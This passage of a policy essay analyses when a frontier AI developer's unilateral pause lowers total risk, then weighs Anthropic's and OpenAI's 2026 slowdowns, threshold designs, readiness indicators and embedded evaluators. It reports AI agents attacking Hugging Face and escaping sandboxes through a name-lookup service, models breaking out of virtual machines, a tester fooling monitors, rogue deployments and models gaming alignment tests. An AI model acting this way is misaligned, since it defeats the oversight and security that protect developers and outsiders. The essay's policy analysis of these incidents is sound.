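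A promise to stop can also make a company less honest with itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years, because nobody yet knows how to achieve the security the policy would then have required. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the threshold, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He expects a company to assess risks more candidly when a bad result doesn't force it to pause.

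Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause whatever its policy said, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. But they disagree with Karnofsky about what a pause would communicate. They think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. They don't think a report in which a developer admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would cause the same reaction. They also point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

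Others felt misled. A commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression.

Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in future, depending on the evidence of danger, who would find it convincing, and the political climate. He has described the circumstances in a private document but doesn't trust himself to turn them into a commitment. That is understandable, but it means rivals can't know what would make Anthropic stop, so they can't promise to stop under the same conditions.

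### When stopping lowers the total risk

Whether stopping helps depends on how much of the halted work rivals take over and how much more dangerous it is when they do it. Suppose Northlake halts work that carries one unit of risk. If rivals do a share *f* of that work because Northlake stopped, and their version is *m* times as risky, the risk from the work goes from 1 to *f* × *m*. Stopping therefore lowers the total only if *f* × *m* is less than 1.

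Take two invented cases in which rivals are three times as risky as Northlake:

- If rivals replace half of the work, the result is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The risk from this work rises by 50%.
- If they replace a fifth of it, the result is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The risk falls by 40%.

When *m* is 3, Northlake stopping leaves total risk unchanged if rivals replace a third of its work. The work rivals were going to do anyway doesn't affect this result, because the risk from that work exists whether or not Northlake stops.

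An average value of *m* can be misleading if the rivals differ a lot. Suppose a fairly careful company takes over 40% of Northlake's work at 1.2 times the risk, and a reckless one takes over 10% at ten times the risk. The total is 0.48 + 1 = 1.48, and about two thirds of it comes from the reckless company, which does a fifth of the replacement work. So a small reckless developer can decide the answer, provided it would expand because Northlake had stopped.

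### What is known about replacement

Nobody has measured *f*, but it must depend on what the developer stops doing. If Northlake withdraws a product and a competitor sells one nearly as good, most customers can switch within days, so *f* may be close to 1. If Northlake cancels a large training run, a rival that hadn't already planned an equivalent one needs chips, staff and money to do it. The rival can't arrange these in two weeks, but it might in two years. Rivals' shortage of computing power should keep *f* down, unless Northlake gives up rented chips that they can then rent.

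Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. This early example is easy to misread because OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT whatever Anthropic did. We can therefore learn little from it about how much extra work OpenAI did because Anthropic waited.

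The same caution applies to forecasts that capabilities will spread. OpenAI expects that advanced hacking ability won't stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. This is a good reason to doubt that one company can keep a capability out of the world by refusing to build it, but it doesn't show that the capability would arrive just as soon if that company held back. Many competitors copy the leader, and they would have less to copy if the leader slowed down.

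The evidence on *m* is a little better. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more careful than the other companies it assessed, but we can't tell from a grade whether a rival is 1.5 or 15 times as risky. For misuse, *m* could be very large if the replacement is an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals. For sabotage by a company's own AI agents, the best-known companies may pose fairly similar risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

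OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more pessimistic about the whole field. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If no leading company is adequately prepared, *m* among them is near 1, and a company that stops reduces the risk as long as rivals replace less than all of its work.

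The argument for carrying on works only if the developer is much safer than whoever would replace it. Any developer that wants to continue has an incentive to believe that it is much safer and that its rivals would quickly take its place.

### What the formula leaves out

A developer's decision to stop can also change how rivals do the work they had already planned. Suppose Northlake's halted work carries one unit of risk and its rivals' existing work carries four. In the first invented case, stopping raises the total from 5 to 5.5. If Northlake's example leads rivals to cut the risk of their existing work by an eighth, the total returns to 5. In the second case, stopping lowers the total from 5 to 4.6. If rivals then see a chance to win and cut enough corners to raise the risk of their existing work by a tenth, the total is back at 5 and the benefit is lost. These side effects could easily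 matter more than replacement.

Amodei thinks AI companies have a strong tendency to imitate each other's responsible practices. He says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. A monitoring tool is also easier to imitate than a decision to earn less money.

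A developer that carries on can also speed up the race. Amodei admits that his strategy works best when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into a race toward superintelligence in order to get them to compete on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Karnofsky says that rivals speed up when the leader pauses. Both effects could be real, and there is no good evidence on which is larger.

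Stopping may also deprive defenders of useful tools. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox. Without the model, it would have had to find them some other way. But a developer like Northlake could halt only its work on a more capable model, and keep using its current one to help defenders and study safety.

Finally, the formula includes the amount of risk but not when it arrives. Suppose Northlake stops and rivals replace enough of its work to keep the total risk the same, but they take six months longer. Stopping has still helped the county hospital, because it gets half of the year it needs to replace its record system.

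### Amodei's case for slowing down

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted help to slow down. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signers.

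*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) went further and said the companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

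Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He adds that the delay would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

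His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work as it happens. Anthropic committed to do this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

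The September plan fits Karnofsky's argument better than its title suggests, because its limits on pace come in the steps that depend on other people, not in the step Anthropic took alone.

Amodei's second essay, in November, set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, which involves no human intervention or understanding. The fifth principle was to pace the frontier more generally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Amodei would rather do this by blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities than by capping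 the computing power companies use for AI research.

Under the speed limit, a company that finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic also took some measures without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is still unhappy with its safety and security by January. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to research more capable models,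 and may lengthen that wait over time.

### Whose time do the measures buy?

Pausing pretraining for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. When the pretraining run starts in January, the company can use anything it has learned since November. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, has modeled how much delay each measure would cause, and his estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

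| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Who mainly gets time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining put off by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate | Anthropic's security and monitoring staff |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps it up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work | Anthropic's alignment and monitoring staff |
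| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months before full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before nearly all white-collar work | Every developer the law covers, and governments and defenders to a smaller extent |

The pretraining delay of two or three days has been more useful to Anthropic than its length suggests. The company moved more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these could be trivial, but a company can evidently get a lot done while it waits. Most of that work protects Anthropic from its own models and from thieves. It also protects outsiders that an escaped agent might attack, but it doesn't fix weaknesses in outsiders' own systems, such as the county hospital's record system.

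The 14-day wait lets staff examine a new model before it starts work on its successor. It could help outsiders too, but only if Anthropic told them at the start of the wait what the model could do. Even then, two weeks is about 4% of the year the hospital needs. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover between a sixth and a quarter of that year.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short the 14-day wait is. He had earlier compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He optimistically assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, and even that overstates the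 delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Lifland is more positive. He calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and likes the idea of practicing the technique before anyone needs a longer version. But his estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company in a hurry might decide that few of its models qualified.

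None of Anthropic's voluntary measures comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. They mostly improve developer readiness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument about everyone else's readiness more directly in July, when he said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. A company that took this literally would have to work out how long hardening takes, which for the hospital is a year.

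### What happened when OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether a leading company can stop by itself. After OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks.

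The pause was far from total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI still described great cost and delays to its frontier research. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the attack alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

On August 7 OpenAI said it would also slow the development of Astra until it had the right safeguards for the model's possibly Critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required this. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI did slow down less than six months later, though the attack on Hugging Face also influenced the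 decision. Karnofsky might fairly reply that two weeks isn't significant.

The repairs failed on September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether while it strengthened its systems. This second pause lasted until October 1.

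Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

OpenAI used some of the time well. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI would have been much worse off if it had discovered these weaknesses through another break-in.

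Rivals did not stop when OpenAI paused. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same day that OpenAI described its new defenses. By October, METR thought Anthropic's pace had probably doubled. But the companies must have begun most of this work before they knew OpenAI would pause, so it isn't evidence that they replaced the work OpenAI had halted.

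Anthropic did strengthen its own defenses. According to Fortune (2026), it built a tool similar to OpenAI's that blocks a model's attempts to escape from tests, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. But it had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, well before OpenAI's first pause. OpenAI's example may have influenced Amodei's later decision to delay pretraining, but in September he cited the attack and the faster pace of research as his reasons for wanting to slow down.

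OpenAI's experience shows that a leading developer can twice halt important work for a couple of weeks and still release one of the strongest models in the world soon afterward. Nobody has tried stopping for six months while competitors continue. OpenAI was also repairing its own failures, so the pauses don't show whether it would stop if its own safeguards were adequate and only others were unprepared.

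Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI both admit slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had just gone public when it announced its delay, and its share price had dipped below the offer price the week before. Investors may tolerate a six-week delay more readily than a year-long one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promises that the company will slow or stop if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also says that technical work inside individual companies won't be enough, and he wants governments and companies to agree on when everyone should slow down.

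### The argument from China

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects even to a regulator that would test models before release. According to Fortune (2026), he calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses, and predicts long queues. He says it would handicap the United States against China, because China would not adopt the same constraints.

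Amodei shares some of this concern. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason for rejecting a full pause. The others are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. He still thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China by other means. He supports three bills in Congress to do this and wants to keep export controls.

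Whether the lead is long enough depends heavily on which estimate is right. Lifland expects the proposed legal wait to cause a delay of two months. That would use up all of Moonshot's lag of at most 52 days, but only a quarter of the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek. Unreleased models on both sides make the real lead hard to know.

Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from China's progress. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and no estimate of the United States' lead is near that long. So he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would favor resuming research as slowly as possible without losing, and looking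 for ways to slow China down.

Karnofsky fears that a pause would waste the lead that makes such a deal possible. He writes that the leader of a race is largely the most credible party to offer a draw, because rivals who expect to win have little reason to accept one. Lifland thinks a pause would make the offer more believable. Both could be right if the pause were short and came with an offer, since a few weeks would lose little of the lead. A long pause without negotiations seems much harder to defend on either view.

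### Would any slowdown do harm?

Slowing down can also harm people. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, holding AI back for a year would probably mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. The county hospital's patients could be harmed either way, because they need both the new treatments and a hospital that can withstand an attack.

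Mowshowitz replies in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people who oppose slowing down often want about the same speed as people who signed the employees' statement. The opponents imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards, while the signers are trying to prevent something far faster. He quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not strapping a giant rocket engine to the car.

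The figures for Anthropic support this up to a point. If it lost two months of a year and worked at double its old pace for the other ten, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. So even with a short wait, new treatments would arrive much sooner than anyone expected a few years ago. This argument is weaker for a pause of many years, like the one Lifland might accept, and people who want such a pause need to show that the danger is great enough to justify what patients would lose.

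### Should careful people leave?

Employees face a similar choice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to quit. A company that lost many of them might find it harder to build its next model. But if it replaced a careful researcher with someone less concerned, *f* for that job would be 1 and *m* would be above 1, so the resignation would make the company more dangerous unless it had some wider effect.

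Karnofsky's view of safety policies also counts against leaving. He thinks they get most of their impact from people inside the company who take them seriously, and that no wording can make up for the absence of those people. The 1,200 employees who signed the July statement got attention largely because of where they worked. But Amodei says that recruits' preferences strongly influence competitors, so the preferences of people who resign should matter too.

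A lot depends on where employees who leave a developer go. Governments and defenders are short of people who understand frontier models, while a developer with thousands of candidates can easily fill its vacancies. A security engineer who left Northlake to work for the county hospital would be easy for Northlake to replace and might save the hospital months.

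## How could a threshold take everyone's readiness into account?

Developers or governments could build other people's readiness into a threshold in at least four ways. A developer could keep a threshold that covers only its own protections and publish a separate statement about the risk to everyone else. It could go ahead only once every developer near the frontier meets the same standard. It could go ahead only if the world will be ready by the time the capability is likely to have spread. Or an outside authority could limit how fast every developer moves.

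A hypothetical case shows how these designs differ. In January, Northlake will finish a model that doubles the pace of its research and can also break into hospital record systems. Its safeguards are strong. Quickbridge, a careless rival, will offer a similar model in July with safeguards that attackers can easily get around. Open-weight models will match Northlake's in November. Once warned, the county hospital will need 12 months to replace its record system.

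### A separate public statement

Under this design, only Northlake has obligations. It must meet its own standard and then publish who else will probably have the capability, when they will have it, how well they will guard it, and what defenders should do.

The statement's value depends on when Northlake publishes it. If Northlake publishes it in January, when it starts using its model, the hospital is ready the following January. By then, the hospital has been exposed to Quickbridge's users for six months and to anyone with an open-weight model for two. If Northlake publishes a forecast three months earlier, the hospital is ready in October, before the open-weight models arrive but three months after Quickbridge's.

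Anthropic's policy comes fairly close to this design because its Risk Reports must cover absolute as well as marginal risk. However, its February report described an industry in which everyone was as careful as Anthropic. A statement useful to the hospital would have to describe Quickbridge as it is. Northlake is ill suited to write that part because it knows little about Quickbridge's safeguards and would gain customers by calling them poor.

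The bigger weakness is that an alarming statement has no consequences. Northlake could truthfully report that hospitals are unprepared and still go ahead immediately.

### One standard for every developer near the frontier

If Northlake has to wait until all its close competitors are safe, how long it waits depends on who counts as close. With a cut-off of three months, Northlake is the only company that counts, so it goes ahead in January. With a cut-off of six months, it has to wait for Quickbridge. With a cut-off of a year, the open-weight developers count too, and they can't meet any standard that relies on monitoring and banning users.

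Suppose Quickbridge's readiness counts towards the threshold, but Quickbridge has no obligations under it. Northlake waits while Quickbridge carries on, so in July the careless company has the most capable model. Quickbridge also has a reason to stay careless, because its failure to prepare holds back a competitor.

The design therefore makes sense only if it binds everyone whose readiness it counts, as in OpenAI's December proposal for shared checks. That would take a law or an enforceable agreement, probably an international one. Even then, it would cover only developers. If Quickbridge and the open-weight developers all met the standard in January, Northlake could go ahead without anyone having checked whether the hospital was ready.

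### Ready by the date of spread

Under this design, Northlake may go ahead if defenders are ready no later than the month the capability spreads. A hospital that hears in January is ready in month 12. If Quickbridge's model counts as spread, the capability spreads in month 6 and the hospital is six months late. If only open-weight models count, it spreads in month 10 and the hospital is two months late.

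Northlake could close the smaller gap by paying for extra engineers so that the hospital finishes in 10 months instead of 12. The design usefully gives a developer a reason to spend money on other people's readiness.

Northlake could also delay its model, but a delay helps only if it slows the followers too. Suppose they arrive *c* months later for every month Northlake waits. To close a gap of two months, Northlake has to wait 2/*c* months:

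- If followers copy everything from Northlake, *c* is 1 and the wait is two months.
- If half of the delay passes on to them, the wait is four months.
- If they do nearly all their own research and *c* is 0.1, the wait is 20 months.

Closing the six-month gap with Quickbridge would take three times as long in each case. Northlake would also have to warn the hospital in January, regardless of what it did with the model, because the hospital can't use a delay it doesn't know about.

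The hospital needs this comparison most, but the dates are hard to estimate. Published estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models run from about two to ten months, so the hospital could be two to ten months late. A developer making its own forecast could also choose a long lag and a short preparation time. Even an honest forecast can be too optimistic, as Anthropic's was when it expected others to take at least six months from June to match Mythos Preview. An independent forecaster with a public record would be better.

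"The world" also needs a definition. If it means every hospital, it will never count as ready. A workable test might name the main targets and check whether nine in ten have finished preparing. Preparing for an engineered virus could take 36 months, which is longer than any realistic lag, so the test would amount to a ban unless someone had started preparing years earlier.

### A limit set from outside

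A limit on pace requires a legislature to create the power to impose it, an authority to see how fast companies are moving, and every covered developer to comply.

Suppose that without a limit, Quickbridge and the open-weight developers would double their pace in January. Their models would then arrive after three and five months, respectively, instead of six and ten. With a limit that kept them at the old pace, the hospital would be ready two months after the open-weight models arrived instead of seven.

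The result is much worse if the limit covers only Northlake. Quickbridge, working at double the pace from another country, would gain a month of ordinary progress every month. It would have the hospital-hacking model by April and overtake Northlake in July.

The authority would also need to be able to measure whatever it limits. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If the legal limit had been 1.5 times the old pace, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it. Lorica also asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. The authority would probably do better to limit something it can observe, such as how soon a company may use a new model in its own research, which is the kind of speed limit Amodei proposes.

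| Design | Who has to act | What happens in the Northlake case | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own threshold plus a public statement | Northlake | Northlake goes ahead in January; the hospital gets a warning but is late unless the warning comes early | Nobody acts on the statement |
| One standard for all developers near the frontier | Every developer within the cut-off | Northlake waits for Quickbridge, which takes the lead in July unless the rule binds it too | The least careful company has a veto |
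| Ready by the date of spread | Northlake, defenders and an independent forecaster | Northlake has to delay, or help the hospital finish sooner | The forecasts are wrong or self-serving, or some defenders are never ready |
| Pace limit from an outside authority | A legislature, a regulator and every developer covered | The hospital keeps the full ten months before open-weight models arrive, but is still two months late | The regulator can't measure the pace or reach foreign developers |

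A developer could start now by combining the public statement with the date comparison. Northlake would publish its best estimates of S and R for a few important groups of defenders, say what it would do about any gap, and let outsiders check the estimates later. This wouldn't stop Quickbridge, but it would make it much harder for Northlake to go ahead without explaining why it expected the hospital to cope.

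### Which signs of readiness can anyone observe?

The designs depend on checkable facts. Five indicators would cover most of these facts, though only the capability lag has regular public estimates. One of the five relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

| Indicator | What to count | Measured already? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | Months from when a leader first has a capability until open-weight models match it | Roughly, but usually from the leader's public release |
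| Accepted safety cases | Share of frontier developers whose safety case an outside body has accepted | No |
| Security against theft | The strongest attackers each developer can keep out, according to outsiders who have tried to break in | Partly; RAND's five levels supply a scale, but the public mostly has developers' own descriptions |
| Time to patch critical flaws | Time from the report of a flaw until most users have installed the fix | Partly; Anthropic's figures cover fixes that maintainers have released, not installed |
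| Government access | Share of frontier developers whose unreleased models and research pace a government may inspect by right | Partly; the laws are public, but most testing before release is voluntary |

The share of accepted safety cases is the hardest to produce. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She adds that researchers can't tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect good behavior or training that taught models to game the tests. An outside body would have to agree on what a safety case must prove before it could accept one.

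Average patch times can also mislead. Anthropic estimated that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, but by November they had released fixes for only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest ones. The time until maintainers have fixed half of all reported flaws would be more informative, and they hadn't reached that point by November.

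For what happens inside developers, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* offers 14 metrics. Chan and colleagues want to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. These metrics seem most relevant to a threshold:

- *Oversight red-teaming experiments* measure the percentage of subversive actions that a company's oversight catches when testers instruct an AI system to sabotage research.
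- *AI subversion incidents* are the number and severity of cases in which AI systems tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehavior.
- *Oversight effectiveness retrospectives* record what proportion of AI-generated code and analysis has defects, how serious they are, how long people took to find them, and how much review the work had received.
- *Compute efficiency improvements* are the yearly percentage reduction in the computation needed for a given level of performance. Needing half as much is a twofold improvement.
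- *Capital share* is the cost of computing for R&D divided by all R&D spending, times 100. If Northlake spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else, its share is 60%. If computing rises to $900 million and nothing else changes, the share is 69%.
- *AI permission lists* set out which actions AI systems may take, such as launching a training run, and how much human review each one needs.

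A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or just that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. Suppose Northlake reports four subversion incidents and Quickbridge reports two, so Quickbridge looks safer. But in red-teaming experiments, Northlake catches 80% of sabotage attempts and Quickbridge catches 10%. If the same rates hold for real incidents, Northlake had about five (4/0.8) and Quickbridge about 20 (2/0.1). The rates may not hold, because a model that tries to subvert research unprompted might behave differently from one following a tester's instructions. Even so, a threshold based only on reported incidents would favor companies that are worse at detecting subversion.

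Some of these figures are sensitive. The paper suggests that companies could give governments confidential reports on subversion incidents, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, the distribution of computing power and capital share, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but hide Quickbridge's figures. A government applying a common standard would need at least the worst company's figures as well as the total.

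Many of the metrics also lag behind events. A company could automate nearly all its research while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still limited its pace. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the metrics. The metrics don't cover whether hospitals and power companies can defend themselves, or how fast regulators adapt. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and think AI companies would struggle to measure such things alone. Cybersecurity and health agencies are better placed to collect this information.

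### Who could judge?

METR has made the most progress toward judging several companies together. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to periodically assess each developer as a whole company, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into public assessments of whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. The evidence would include tests of the most advanced models, real-world effects and information from the companies.

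METR first tried this between February 16 and March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each on what to disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

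METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026.

The companies' monitoring was uneven. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once, so METR thought the same attack would be very hard for current models, which do much of their thinking in readable text. A result like this is much better evidence of a developer's readiness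 than a promise to monitor its agents.

METR's pilot couldn't yet support a threshold for the whole industry. None of its four participants was a Chinese open-weight developer. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left without the public knowing. A careless company like Quickbridge would have good reason to leave. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Those choices are understandable because METR depends on the companies' cooperation, but a common standard only works if someone is willing to name the companies that fail it.

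METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Cotra thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence, because companies have published so little that is worth verifying. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run such an investigation, criticizes the current requirement that evaluators justify in advance all the information they want to share. Full openness about research would make rules for alignment much simpler to design and enforce. It would also give Quickbridge everything Northlake had learned about speeding up research, shortening the lag the hospital depends on.

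### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff, can see things that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a model just before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show how the company's own procedures work, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

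In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

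Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The daily access may be similar, but bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change. METR can only publish, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment. The assessment did include a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access would not have settled every question.

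OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a lot to the hospital, which may have only ten months between when Northlake reaches a capability and when everyone has it.

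GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. The assessments would start with how companies monitor their agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build.

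Staffing should be manageable. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took the equivalent of two and a half people about 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at ten developers would take 1,100 person-weeks a year, or about 23 full-time staff. A full safety assessment would take more, but that is very few people for this industry. Finding enough qualified people who don't depend on the companies could be harder, as could getting access to the least careful companies.

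Governments could help most by giving outside evaluators access to developers. In its comment on the US AI Action Plan, METR urged the government to measure how far leading developers have automated their research and to prepare rules that would require outside oversight of the largest projects. With such rules, Quickbridge could no longer keep evaluators out. A cybersecurity agency would still have to judge the hospital's readiness, because an evaluator at Northlake's offices can't know how old the hospital's record system is.

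### Objections

A developer can't control how ready other people are, but it still has to consider their readiness, just as a pilot has to consider the weather before taking off. Under a fair threshold, Northlake would be responsible only for its own decisions, such as how early it warns the hospital and whether it helps pay for repairs.

Northlake also knows little about its rivals. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell Northlake only what it needs, for example that nobody else will have a comparable model within three months. Even this is commercially valuable, so the companies would have to consent to the disclosure or a law would have to allow it. Without such an evaluator, Northlake could use the shortest credible estimate of its rivals' lag to decide when to warn defenders. It shouldn't use the same estimate to justify racing, because a developer that always assumes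 its rivals are close will never think it has time to wait.

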